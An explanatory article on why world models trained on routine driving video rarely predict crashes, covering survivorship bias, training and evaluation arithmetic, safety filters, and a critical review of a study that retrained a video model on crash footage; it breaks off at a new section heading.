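# Rare dangerous events in world models trained on ordinary data

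## World models, latent states and why recordings hold few disasters

A world model is a simulator, now almost always a neural network, that has learned from recordings how an environment changes and can predict the results of an action before anyone takes it. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a control system described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which an extra module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Robots and driving systems now use world models to compare possible actions, game-playing programs train inside them, and engineers use them to test other systems.

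Most world models learn from ordinary data, meaning recordings of routine activity that nobody selected for accidents or failures. Hours of driving, cooking or warehouse video contain very few collisions, burns or fires. A model can therefore predict routine scenes very well but be unreliable when a wrong prediction could hurt somebody. Checking for this weakness requires knowing the parts of a world model and what information each part can lose.

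### One decision by a self-driving van

Suppose a van is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car 20 metres ahead. The planning software proposes two actions: keep going, or brake at 5 metres per second squared.

First, the encoder turns the camera image, usually together with a few earlier images and actions, into a short list of numbers called the latent state. Zidan and colleagues report that the encoder in an influential system by David Ha and Schmidhuber reduced a frame of 64 by 64 pixels to 32 numbers. A colour frame of that size has 12,288 values, 384 times as many. If the encoder works well, the latent state still contains the pedestrian's position and direction and the gap to the van.

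The latent dynamics predict the next latent state from the current latent state z and a candidate action a, zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ). The program feeds each prediction back in with the next action, and the resulting chain of predicted states is called a rollout. A rollout uses no new camera images, and researchers often say that the model "imagines" the future. With half-second steps, an accurate rollout for "keep going" shows the gap shrinking from 20 metres to 15, 10, 5 and then 0, with contact after two seconds. In the rollout for "brake", the van stops after two seconds, 10 metres short of the pedestrian.

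A decision rule then scores the rollouts. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gives a typical rule. The score is S × (weighted average of T, P and C), where T measures how long the van keeps a safe clearance, P measures progress, C measures comfort, and S is a safety gate that falls when the rollout contains a collision. All four lie between 0 and 1. With equal weights and made-up numbers, braking might get T = 1, P = 0.4, C = 0.5 and S = 1, for a score of 0.63. Keeping going has S = 0 and so scores 0, which means the van brakes.

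If the same model wrongly predicts that the pedestrian steps back to the kerb, "keep going" gets full marks on every term, scores 1.0 and is chosen. The scoring rule is not at fault, and the predicted scene may look entirely natural. Such errors are also more harmful than their frequency suggests, because the rule picks the highest-scoring candidate. If a planner compares a hundred candidate paths and the model is too optimistic about one of them, that path is the most likely to be chosen. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works on the safety of such systems, lists this among the main ways a prediction error can lead to an unsafe action.

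### Generating video or predicting latent states

Some world models also contain a decoder, which turns latent states back into images. Zidan and colleagues list it as optional, and including it changes the training objective.

A model that generates video learns by comparing its predicted frames with the recorded ones, or with a compressed version from which a decoder can restore them. A latent-only model never has to reproduce the picture, because it learns by comparing its predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the real next frame. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the latent-only design to driving, describes a progression from early models that predicted pixels directly, to later ones that predicted latent states but still had to reconstruct the pixels, to recent ones that drop reconstruction altogether. The best-known family of this last type is called joint-embedding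 predictive architecture, or JEPA, after a proposal by Yann LeCun.

There are strong engineering reasons for a world model not to predict pixels. Pixel prediction gives the model rich supervision, as *QQWorld* (2026) puts it, but forces it to represent visual detail that may be irrelevant to control and makes repeated rollouts compute-intensive.

For rare dangers, the comparison between pixel training and latent-only training is less clear. Pixel training penalises a model for omitting a distant pedestrian only in proportion to the few pixels the pedestrian covers. Latent-only training has no such penalty, and the encoder can lower its own error by discarding whatever is hard to predict. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder maps every image to the same vector, the dynamics predict that vector perfectly, and the model is useless. *LeWorldModel* (2026) prevents collapse by pushing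 the latent states towards a spread-out Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. This keeps the latent states varied overall but does not require them to carry any particular fact, such as the presence of a child on the road. The paper also lists as a limitation its dependence on datasets "with sufficient coverage", where coverage means how densely the training data sample a region of situations and actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) cites a result by Toso and colleagues that an encoder can minimise the latent prediction objective while discarding every unstable mode of a system. Unstable modes are the components of motion that grow when nobody corrects them, as when a stacked load begins to tip, so they matter more for safety than most other components.

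The two designs also need different checks. Anybody can watch a generated video and see whether the van hits the pedestrian, but a latent-only model produces no video, so checking it requires a separate test of what its latent states contain. Wang and colleagues warn that realistic images can still conceal wrong physics and wrong consequences.

### Where a danger can be lost

If the van in the earlier example hits the pedestrian, the information that could have prevented the collision may have disappeared at any of four points.

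1. The sensor never showed it. The pedestrian was still behind the parked car, or the camera delivered an old frame. Mootz and colleagues prove the obvious but important consequence: if two situations produce the same observation, they get the same latent state under every encoder. Only a better view, another sensor or a memory of earlier frames can help.
2. The encoder dropped it. The pedestrian is in the image and missing from the latent state. A second encoder reading the same image could recover the information.
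3. The dynamics steer away from it. The latent state carries the pedestrian, but the rollout drifts towards a harmless ending, for instance one in which the pedestrian stops short.
4. The decision rule ignores it. The rollout ends in a collision and the van drives on regardless, because the score has no term for collisions, gives that term too little weight, or sets the alarm threshold too high.

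Wang and colleagues use six stages, which also cover failures after the decision, such as brakes that respond too late, and errors introduced later by updates to the model. They assign each failure to the earliest point where something safety-relevant went wrong, and do not count its later effects as separate causes. The same rule works for the shorter list. All four of the losses above end in the same kind of collision, and Wang and colleagues note that a collision alone cannot establish where the failure began.

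Thin training data is best understood as a cause of such losses. A shortage of crashes can mean that the encoder does not learn to keep the relevant detail, the dynamics model has no examples of how a collision unfolds, and a learned alarm has nothing to calibrate against. Wang and colleagues instead classify missing data as a failure of the observation stage. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More crash footage may repair the dynamics but do nothing to reveal a pedestrian the camera could not see.

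### Why recordings hold few disasters

Recordings hold few disasters for three reasons, and the best known is that disasters are rare. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this a curse because rarity combines with enormous variety in weather, road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby. They write that in perception tasks, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, whereas the usual methods for rebalancing a dataset handle ratios below about a thousand to one. The problem also worsens as cars get safer, because a safer car meets fewer of the events it could learn from. In a longer preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) estimate that a car as safe as a human driver would travel about 100 million miles for each fatal event. They expect the same difficulty in medical diagnosis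 and aerospace.

If dangerous events were only rare, more time or money would be enough to record them. But engineers also cannot stage them in any quantity, since nobody may drive vans into pedestrians to collect footage. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* describes this obstacle and a subtler one, which is that the people who make the recordings avert most conflicts before they escalate. When a professional driver notices a pedestrian stepping out and brakes, the log records a dangerous moment followed by a safe ending. The large public driving datasets nuScenes, OpenDV and NAVSIM consist almost entirely of collision-free driving, and the risky interactions they do contain nearly always end well. The paper calls the resulting distortion survivorship bias.

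Collecting more of the same data can make up for accidents being rare, but not for their being averted. A hundred times as many logs would contain a hundred times as many near misses, again with safe endings. The data lack examples of a dangerous situation paired with the wrong action. Wang and colleagues point out that a dataset may contain many observations of a scene but few outcomes for one particular action in that scene. The van's log repeatedly shows braking in front of pedestrians but almost never shows driving on, and the planner needs an accurate rollout of driving on in order to reject it.

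Liu and Feng hope that better generalisation could replace rare-event data, because people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, mostly without crashing. This is a fair point, although learner drivers already have some seventeen years of physical experience, including bumping into things. Whether a network trained on uneventful video learns anything equivalent is an empirical question. If a general grasp of motion and contact carries over to crashes, the missing footage matters much less.

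### What one event in ten thousand does to training

A world model's training loss is its average prediction error over all training clips. Suppose one of 10,000 clips contains a collision, and the model's error is 0.10 on each ordinary clip but 1.00 on the collision, because it always predicts that traffic continues safely. The average is then (9,999 × 0.10 + 1.00) / 10,000 = 0.10009. If the model learned to predict the collision as well as everything else, the average would fall by 0.09 per cent, to 0.10000. Reducing the error on ordinary clips by 0.1 per cent, for example by rendering road texture slightly better, would lower the average by more.

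Collisions make up an even smaller share of the training data than the number of collision clips suggests. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* notes that the decisive changes in a dangerous scene often happen fast and occupy a small part of the image, while the standard loss weights all parts equally and so mainly reflects background and general appearance. If one clip in 10,000 shows a collision, and the collision differs from a safe continuation in 5 per cent of the picture during 10 of 25 frames, the difference makes up 2 per cent of that clip and two parts in a million of the training set.

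Liu and Feng give the difficulty a mathematical form. A neural network trains in steps. At each step the training program computes, for every clip in a batch, the direction in which the network's parameters should move to reduce the error on that clip (the gradient), and then moves them along the average of those directions. Liu and Feng compare this ordinary average with one in which every routine clip counts as zero, so that only the safety-critical clips contribute. Write ρ for the share of safety-critical clips, Y for one component of the gradient and μ for its true mean. They assume that

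- the gradients of routine clips cancel out on average, so both averages aim at the same μ;
- Y² has the same average size in critical clips as in the whole dataset.

The variance per clip is then E[Y²] − μ² for the ordinary average and ρE[Y²] − μ² for the restricted one, where E denotes the mean over the data. Dividing the second expression by ρ gives E[Y²] − μ²/ρ, which cannot exceed the first. The ordinary average therefore has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the restricted one, or at least ten thousand times for one event in 10,000 clips and a million times for one in a million. The network's training signal is correct on average, but it is so noisy that learning from it may take an impractical number of clips.

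The exact factor is probably unreliable for a world model, because the theorem's two assumptions are unlikely to hold well together. Liu and Feng argue that the assumption about Y² holds best early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. But a world model must also predict routine traffic, and the gradients of routine clips cancel only late in training, once the model has little left to learn from them. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption is strictly necessary in practice, and that the variance still rises steeply with rarity when routine clips contribute almost nothing. The theorem supports that qualitative claim, and it explains why they suggest training on a concentrated set of rare events. In the 2022 version they specify that the set needs near misses as well as crashes, since the training signal depends on the contrast between having an accident and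 avoiding one.

### Accuracy, recall and probes

Rarity also distorts evaluation. A classifier that labels every one of the same 10,000 clips "safe" is 99.99 per cent accurate, even though it misses the only collision.

Three other measures avoid this problem. Recall is the share of dangerous cases that a classifier flags. The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of safe cases that it does not flag. The always-safe classifier has a recall of 0, a false alarm rate of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent, which is also what a coin toss would average.

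On a million clips that include 100 collisions, a good classifier with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false alarm rate catches 90 collisions and raises 9,999 false alarms. Its balanced accuracy is 94.5 per cent, but its plain accuracy is 99.0 per cent, lower than the 99.99 per cent of a classifier that never warns. Balanced accuracy doesn't show that fewer than one in a hundred of the alarms is genuine, and a van that braked hard at every alarm would itself be a hazard. Recall and the false alarm rate should therefore be reported together. For models that generate video, the equivalent measures are collision recall, the share of real collisions for which the generated future also contains one, and the false collision rate, the share of uneventful scenes for which the model generates a collision.

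Researchers use a probe to test whether a latent state contains a given fact, such as "there is a pedestrian in the lane". They freeze the world model, run labelled recordings through its encoder, and train a small classifier to predict the fact from the resulting numbers. High balanced accuracy on recordings held back from the probe's training means that the latent state contains the fact. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the fact is absent, because the fact may be encoded in a form too complex for a small classifier, or the probe may have had too few examples. A useful control is to train a classifier on the raw images as well. If it succeeds where the probe fails, the encoder is probably the cause. A successful probe does not show whether the dynamics use the fact, so Wang and colleagues ask for further evidence, such as prediction errors reported separately for rare hazards and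 a check of whether those errors change the decision.

### Conformal calibration and its price

An alarm that uses the latent state to give each proposed action a danger score needs a threshold above which the system refuses the action. Conformal calibration sets this threshold with a statistical guarantee. Mootz and colleagues use it for latent safety filters, which are monitors that replace a proposed action when they predict failure.

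The procedure needs n examples of real hazards that were not used in training. For a tolerable miss rate d, the threshold is the k-th lowest score among these hazards, where k is d × (n + 1) rounded down. The system refuses every action that scores at or above the threshold. If a new hazard comes from the same source as the others, the system misses it with probability at most d. This is because the new hazard's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, and it falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the k lowest. The chance of that is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than d.

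The method works only if k is at least 1, which requires n ≥ 1/d − 1 held-out hazards. A miss rate of 2 per cent therefore requires at least 49 hazards, and a miss rate of 0.1 per cent requires 999. If one clip in 10,000 contains a hazard, finding that many would take roughly half a million and ten million clips respectively. At one fatal event per 100 million miles, recording 49 fatal events would take about 4.9 billion miles.

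At the minimum sample size, the threshold equals the lowest score in the calibration set, so one unusual hazard that the classifier rated as harmless can lower it enough to make the system refuse many safe actions. Mootz and colleagues emphasise that the bound on misses holds however poor the classifier is, but a worse classifier typically refuses more safe actions. The bound applies to the average miss rate over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. With 49 independently drawn hazards and a 2 per cent target, the true miss rate exceeds 2 per cent for about 37 per cent of the sets one might draw, and 5 per cent for about 8 per cent.

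Ensuring that the hazards come from the same source is harder than collecting enough of them. Engineers with too few real collisions may calibrate on staged or simulated ones, but the bound then covers staged or simulated hazards. It holds on the road only to the extent that real pedestrians produce the same distribution of scores as a dummy on a trolley.

### Safety arguments that rest on a world model

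Some AI safety proposals would use world models for much more than deciding whether to brake or drive on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

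Their case against relying on tests alone fits the arithmetic of rare events. They accept that a million miles without a safety driver intervening suggests a failure rate below one per million miles in the same conditions. Establishing that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million miles. If fatal events occur once per 100 million miles, the same approach would take hundreds of millions of miles, and the result might no longer hold if conditions changed, for example if other drivers became more aggressive around autonomous cars.

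Errors in the world model carry over to the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and give a simple example. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven to meet its specification over n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ten steps per second, an hour of driving is 36,000 steps, so an ε of one in a million gives a lower bound of 96.5 per cent. Raising the bound to 99.9 per cent requires an ε below about three in a hundred million. The average error on ordinary recordings cannot establish that ε is this low in dangerous moments, when a model trained on those recordings is likely to be least accurate.

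They rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3. They want the model to represent its own uncertainty and, where feasible, to over-approximate the possible effects, erring towards including too many bad outcomes. Survivorship bias makes a learned model err towards including too few. Their example for autonomous vehicles combines learned parts with parts written by experts. It also has monitors that check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold, and hand over to a backup system if they do not. To the objection that the world is too complex to model, they reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is persuasive for a model whose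 assumptions people can read, but when the model's state is a list of 32 unlabelled numbers, the assumption that pedestrians always step back is not written anywhere.

Later work has tried to make learned models easier to check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent refine a predictive model while building a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can analyse. But a model can be checkable and still describe the world wrongly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested world models that large language models had written as code, one of the routes that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Of 135 models of games, 134 passed a mechanical validity audit, so a verifier would have accepted them as a basis for its proofs, but only 28 exactly matched the reference description of the game. This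 ratio does not carry over to robots or cars, because the benchmark is small and hand-made, covers only discrete, non-physical games, and penalises some harmless differences in level of detail.

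## Crashes that driving video models do not imagine

If survivorship bias shapes what a driving model learns, the effect should be easiest to see moments before a crash, when the crash is almost unavoidable. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested this on two published video-generating models, Vista and GEM.

*Vista* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) and *GEM* (Hassan, Stapf and colleagues, 2024) both build on Stable Video Diffusion, a general-purpose diffusion model that turns a still image into a short clip. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a video remains. *Vista* adapted it to traffic with 1,740 hours of driving video. *GEM* used 3,211 hours, plus first-person recordings of people and drone flights. A user supplies a starting image and a path for the car carrying the camera, and either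 model generates 25 frames of what the camera would record along that path.

Vista and GEM both score well on the usual measures. Gao and colleagues reported that Vista's frames were 55 per cent closer to real footage than those of the best earlier driving model, on a standard score called FID. When Hassan and colleagues asked people to compare 15-second clips, GEM got 75 votes for realism and Vista got 23. Neither evaluation tested whether scenes that should end in a collision did.

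### Half a second before impact

The Wisconsin team took its test scenes from MM-AU, a collection of dashcam accident videos. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-safety datasets, counts 11,727 videos in 58 accident categories. According to *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (2024), which introduced the collection, the videos come from four earlier accident datasets and from video sites such as YouTube and Bilibili.

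The team chose 100 accidents involving the camera car from the MM-AU validation set. For each accident, it started four predictions, about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the annotated moment of impact. The models received one image and the path the camera car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. They produced one clip per start, or 400 clips per model. A rater labelled every clip "collision" or "no collision" by eye, with the model names hidden and the clips in random order.

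Every recording ends in a crash, so an accurate model should generate a larger share of the crashes as the starting point moves closer to impact. A model that starts 2.0 seconds before impact can reasonably generate a video without a crash, because the other driver might still swerve. At 0.5 seconds, a crash is almost unavoidable. The van in the earlier example, which needs 10 metres to stop, would be 5 metres from the point of impact.

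At that last start, Vista generated the crash in 9 of the 100 scenes (95 per cent confidence interval about 5 to 16 per cent) and GEM in 12 (7 to 20). A third model, which the team built to fix this failure, generated it in 86 (78 to 91). Recall for Vista and GEM rose as the start moved closer to the impact but stayed low at all four starts.

Labelling by eye leaves some room for error. A camera behind the windscreen does not show the car's own bumper touching anything, so raters have to judge whether a low-speed rear-end collision happened, and the paper gives no figure for agreement between them. The annotated times are also imperfect. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* describes an MM-AU video whose label marks the end of the accident 46 frames too early. Neither problem could plausibly produce a gap of more than 70 percentage points, especially since mistimed labels affect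 all three models alike.

### How the crash disappears

For the 0.5-second start, the team sorted every collision-free clip by what had happened to the collision:

- The camera car leaves its path. It slows, stops or turns, although the model received a path that leads into the collision.
- The gap stops closing. The other vehicle moves in step with the camera car, or the scene freezes or falls apart.
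- The other road user changes speed or direction and avoids the conflict.
- The other road user fades out of the picture.

For both Vista and GEM, the most common outcome was that the camera car left its path. This outcome and the one in which the gap between the vehicles never closes accounted for nearly two-thirds of all scenes. In one recording, a van crosses in front of the camera car and the two collide. In Vista's version the van disappears after a few frames, and in GEM's version the camera car stops. In another recording, the camera car runs into the vehicle ahead. In Vista's version the two cars keep moving at the same speed, and in GEM's version the car in front accelerates away.

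The team attributes all four outcomes to one optimistic bias, but I'd separate them. A vanishing van is a wrong prediction about the world. When the camera car leaves its path, the model has failed to carry out the action, so a planner testing what happens if the car drives on gets a video of what happens if it brakes. Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) had already described this second problem in *ReSim*, a driving model from a group that includes several of Vista's developers. They found that models trained only on expert driving often ignored a dangerous steering command and produced "consistently safe yet inaccurate imaginations".

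Survivorship bias can cause poor path-following, since careful drivers rarely take dangerous paths, but there are other causes. Gao and colleagues designed Vista to take up to three consecutive images, because three are needed to work out position, speed and acceleration together. On nuScenes, Vista's average deviation from a given path was 0.84 with three images and 1.56 with one, and the Wisconsin test supplied only one. GEM's path control was weak on the same dataset even without any danger. Supplying the path reduced its average error only from 3.24 to 3.07, partly because most nuScenes clips go straight.

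A single still image also does not show whether the car ahead is parked or pulling away. All three models had only one image to work from, and Vista would probably have done somewhat better with three. The new model reached 86 per cent with one, so it must have inferred the missing speeds from what usually follows such an image in its training data.

### A training set in which two clips in five are crashes

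The team calls its repaired model the neutral world model. Like Vista and GEM, it starts from Stable Video Diffusion. The team trained it on 25-frame clips, of which 7,700 came from nuScenes, a dataset of ordinary city driving. MM-AU supplied 6,194 clips that contain a crash and 1,745 uneventful ones, taken from the early part of longer videos. Because most driving is straight, the team repeated every clip with a turn five times, after which crash clips made up 41 per cent of the 23,511 training examples.

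If one clip in 10,000 shows a road crash, crashes appear at about 4,100 times their natural frequency. This is a strong version of the concentrated training that Liu and Feng proposed.

The team trained the model in two stages. They first adjusted the whole denoising network on both datasets, using the ordinary loss. They then froze that network and trained an added branch that takes in the camera car's path and, optionally, boxes showing where other road users will be in each frame. The two stages used 1,496 GPU-hours on A100s.

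The second stage also changed the loss, which normally counts errors at every position of the latent state alike. The team multiplied each squared error by a weight:

W = 1 + q × Ā

Here q is 1 for frames with boxes and 0 for frames without them, and Ā is large where the boxes are. To compute Ā, the team draws the boxes as a mask, runs the mask through the image encoder, subtracts the code for an empty mask and squares the result. Each latent position holds four numbers, one per channel. The team then scales the values so that, within each channel, their squares add up to 1 over all frames and positions. No position counts for less than it did before, so the model should not get worse at ordinary scenery.

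The extra weight is small. A clip has 25 × 40 × 64 = 64,000 positions per channel. Suppose the only other road user is a car that fills 5 per cent of the picture throughout, or 3,200 positions, and that the encoder responds equally at each of them. Then Ā is 1/√3,200, about 0.018, and errors on the car count for 1.8 per cent more than errors on the sky. For a lone pedestrian who covers 5 positions in each of 10 frames, Ā is 1/√50, about 0.14. Real encoders respond unevenly, so some positions get more weight than this. The formula favours small objects, which fits the team's finding that the weighting helped most with pedestrians.

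There is a more basic reason to doubt that the weighting did much in the crash test. The test gives the model no boxes for future frames, and when a training frame has no boxes, q is 0 and the loss is the ordinary one. The weighting could therefore help only indirectly, through parts of the added branch that it had shaped on examples with boxes. Extra weight on moving cars also cannot teach a model about collisions if the recordings contain none. Vista missed 91 of 100 crashes even though Gao and colleagues had already given extra weight to regions where the predicted motion differs from the recorded motion.

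### Crash footage or familiar footage

The team attributes the improvement to crash footage, but the new model differs from Vista and GEM in several ways. It had also trained on thousands of clips from the same collection as the test scenes, recorded on similar roads with the same low-quality cameras, which might be part of why it did better.

An ablation, which removes one ingredient and measures the difference, could settle this. The team had the data to train the same model on nuScenes and the 1,745 uneventful MM-AU clips, without the crashes, but the supplement contains no such experiment. The only training ablation removes the box weighting, and it uses 158 nuScenes scenes for which a program called STRIVE had devised dangerous and evasive paths. With the weighting, the generated road users kept closer to their prescribed boxes. Because the danger is prescribed, this test measures how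 closely the model follows a given collision course and cannot show whether the model would have predicted one.

GEM provides some evidence against the familiarity explanation. The Wisconsin paper presents both baselines as models that learned from almost collision-free driving, but Hassan and colleagues list two accident collections in GEM's training data, 13.9 hours from DoTA and 6.25 hours from CarCrashDataset. MM-AU draws on the same two collections, so GEM may even have trained on some of the test scenes. It was also familiar with the paths, because the Wisconsin team estimated them with software that Hassan and colleagues had released. GEM still imagined only 12 crashes in 100, so some exposure to dashcam accidents is evidently not enough. Accident footage made up about 0.6 per cent of its driving hours, though, and much of that footage must show the uneventful driving before the accident.

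To train ReSim, Yang and colleagues added footage from CARLA, a driving simulator, in which a program chose steering and speed at random, driving off the road and into things. The simulator footage, which also included some competent driving, made up 88,000 of about 4.2 million training clips. They then trained the same model without the simulator footage and tested both versions on 300 scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. In each scene, one of two driving programs fails and the other succeeds, and the model had to pick the better plan. The plans chosen by the model trained with simulator footage scored 74.1 out of 100 on average, compared with 69.7 for the model trained without it. Vista's choices scored 59.2, and perfect choices would have scored 94.2.

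That gain seems to come from something the model learned from dangerous driving. Visual familiarity cannot explain it, because a simulator looks less like NAVSIM's real streets than the rest of the training data does. The gain accounts for only 4.4 points of the Wisconsin model's 14.9-point lead over Vista. The rest came from other differences, such as a newer video generator and a different loss.

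The paths in the crash test are a bigger worry than the look of the footage. The team estimated each path from the whole video, including the part after the impact, and gave the models the camera car's position at frames 5, 10, 15 and 20. The clips run at six frames per second, so the first position comes about 0.83 seconds after the start. When a prediction starts 0.5 seconds before impact, all four positions come after the crash.

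A path that stops short or jerks sideways is a strong sign that something has hit the car. Only the new model had trained on thousands of examples in which such paths accompany visible collisions. Following these paths may also have caused some of the baselines' apparent failures. If the real car stopped abruptly because it hit a van, a model that follows the path but does not generate the collision will show the car stopping just in front of the van, and a rater will reasonably label this as an avoided collision.

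Vista and GEM also generate ten frames per second, so their 25 frames last 2.5 seconds, while the new model's last four. The paper does not report whether the team rescaled the paths to account for this difference. If it did not, the baselines would have had to follow cars that appeared to move at 1.7 times their real speed.

The 9 and 12 per cent results are still not good, but 86 per cent is probably too high an estimate of how often the model would foresee a crash from a planned path, because a planned path contains no information about what happens after the impact.

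### False collisions and the base rate

A model trained on so many crashes might also generate them where none happened. The team tested all three models for this on 150 collision-free clips, 100 from nuScenes and 50 from MM-AU. On nuScenes, none of the models had a false collision rate above 1 per cent. On MM-AU, the rate was 8 per cent (four clips) for the new model and 2 per cent (one clip) each for Vista and GEM. With only 50 clips, the confidence interval around 8 per cent runs from about 3 to 19 per cent.

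The MM-AU result rules out the simplest explanation of the 86 per cent, that the new model generates a crash whenever the picture looks like a dashcam video. Four-fifths of its MM-AU training examples contained a crash, so a model that relied on appearance alone would have had a false collision rate far above 8 per cent.

The collision-free clips are easy ones. The team took the MM-AU clips from the start of each video, before anything abnormal begins, and nuScenes consists of routine city traffic. Near misses are harder, because they can look exactly like crashes half a second beforehand. A model that generated a collision whenever another vehicle looked large in the image would do well on both tests but get every near miss wrong. Since all MM-AU videos show accidents, a proper test would need near misses from another source.

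Even if the 8 per cent figure held for all driving, nearly all imagined crashes would be false. If one moment in 10,000 precedes a crash, as in the collision classifier example, a million moments include 100 that do. The new model would imagine 86 of those crashes and 79,992 false ones, so only about 0.1 per cent of its imagined crashes would be real.

| Model | Collision recall, 0.5 s before impact | False collision rate, MM-AU | Real crashes per 1,000 imagined |
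|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | 0.4 |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | 0.6 |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% | 1.1 |

The last column assumes one crash per 10,000 moments. The new model is only about twice as good as the others on that measure, and its main advantage is that it misses far fewer crashes. If we used the 1 per cent rate from nuScenes instead of the 8 per cent, about 8.5 of every 1,000 imagined crashes would be real.

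For half of the imagined crashes to be real, the false collision rate would have to fall to about 0.0086 per cent, or one clip in 11,600. Confirming a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence would take roughly 35,000 uneventful clips with no false collisions, and the team tested only 150.

The effect of a falsely imagined crash depends on how the car responds to it. If the car braked for each one and made a decision every four seconds, a rate of 8 per cent would mean a needless stop about every 50 seconds. A planner that compares several candidate paths is less affected, though it still brakes needlessly at times. If the model imagines the same false crash on every path, the ranking may hardly change, and if it imagines one on a single path, the car takes another path that is usually nearly as good.

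### From imagined crashes to braking

The team tested this use of the model directly, with a scoring rule like the one described earlier for the self-driving van. A detector finds road users in the generated video and estimates their distance from the car. If one comes within half a metre t seconds into a four-second rollout, the safety gate S falls from 1 to 0.5 × t/4, so even a conflict at the end halves the score.

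An optimistic rollout also distorts the progress term, which depends on the traffic the world model predicts. The term rewards getting ahead unless the model predicts a conflict if the car simply carries on, in which case it rewards slowing down. A model that misses the pedestrian therefore leaves S at 1 and rewards the car for speed.

The first experiment used 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two driving programs, ExploreVLA and AutoVLA, had each proposed a path. In every scene, one path scored above 0.9 on the benchmark's scale and the other below 0.2, and each program had the better path in half of the scenes. Paths chosen using Vista's rollouts averaged 0.637, and those chosen using the new model's rollouts averaged 0.783. Perfect choices would have averaged 0.959.

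Choosing by coin toss would give between 0.48 and 0.58, depending on how bad the bad paths were. The same arithmetic suggests that Vista led to the right choice in roughly 58 to 66 per cent of the scenes and the new model in 77 to 82 per cent. Because the team picked scenes where the two programs disagreed sharply, the figures don't show how often a world model would improve on either program in ordinary traffic.

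For the second experiment, the team drove a Ford research van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart while someone pulled the cart across the van's path. They ran six trials on a controlled route in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, in February and March 2026. Two trials took place in snow, and in three trials the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle. The van approached at 2 to 4 metres per second, and a human driver braked each time. From each recording, the team picked five images from before the crossing and five from the driver's response. For each image, the models had to choose between driving on and braking, and the driver's action counted as correct.

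Before the crossing, Vista was right for all 30 images and the new model for 27. During the response, the new model chose to brake for all 30 images and Vista for only 9. Vista's balanced accuracy was 65 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent that a rule of always driving on would score, and the new model's was 95 per cent. The new model's three errors all came at the last image before the dummy began to move, when it braked too early.

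In one example, the new model scored driving on at 0.06 and braking at 0.98, while Vista scored them at 0.75 and 0.59. In Vista's rollouts, the dummy often stayed at the same distance while the van drove on. The same error appeared in the dashcam test, where the gap should have closed but did not.

The trials are small. Their sixty images come from only six approaches, so they amount to far fewer than sixty independent tests. The team also chose the images by hand, and everything happened at one site at low speed. I still find the trials more persuasive than the larger dashcam test, because they avoid its two main problems and the new model still did better. Neither model had trained on footage from the van, and the path for driving on was a plan with no collision recorded in it.

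The trials also help locate the fault. The team froze the image encoder, which compresses a frame from 491,520 values to 10,240, during both stages of training and changed only the network that predicts later frames from this code. After retraining, that network could predict the conflict with the dummy from the code for a single image, so the encoder had preserved the necessary information. The older models start from the same video generator, so their failure to predict the danger most likely lies in their dynamics.

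This inference would be stronger if the team had retrained Vista itself. It also concerns an encoder whose output can be decoded back into the picture, and the encoder of a latent-only model might still omit the pedestrian.

The new model is too slow for a car to use while driving. It needs about 23 seconds on one graphics processor to generate a four-second clip, and choosing between two paths requires two clips. A van travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 230 metres in the time it takes to generate one. To speed up the model, the team suggests faster sampling and training a smaller model to imitate the large one.

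The other problem lies with the driving programs that propose the paths. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) found that current programs do not brake reliably for hazards ahead. In one experiment, it inserted obstacles into 300 recorded scenes and had a program called ReCogDrive sample a group of 32 paths for each, in order to reward the better ones. The reward would have reinforced a safe path in only 1.3 per cent of the groups, which suggests that the program seldom proposes one. Even a world model that predicts every crash correctly can only choose among the paths it receives, so if all of them lead into the obstacle, a braking path has to be added.

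## Predicting crashes from dashcam video with a general video encoder

The retrained video model in the Wisconsin experiments takes about 23 seconds to generate four seconds of driving. A latent-only model generates no pictures and can run fast enough for a moving car, but it helps with safety only if its latent states contain the signs of an approaching crash. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from Nexar, a company that sells dashcams and collects their recordings. Nexar further trained V-JEPA 2, a general-purpose video encoder from Meta, on labelled dashcam clips to estimate the probability that the car carrying the camera is about to crash. *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, BADAS-1.0.

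### How V-JEPA 2 learns without labels

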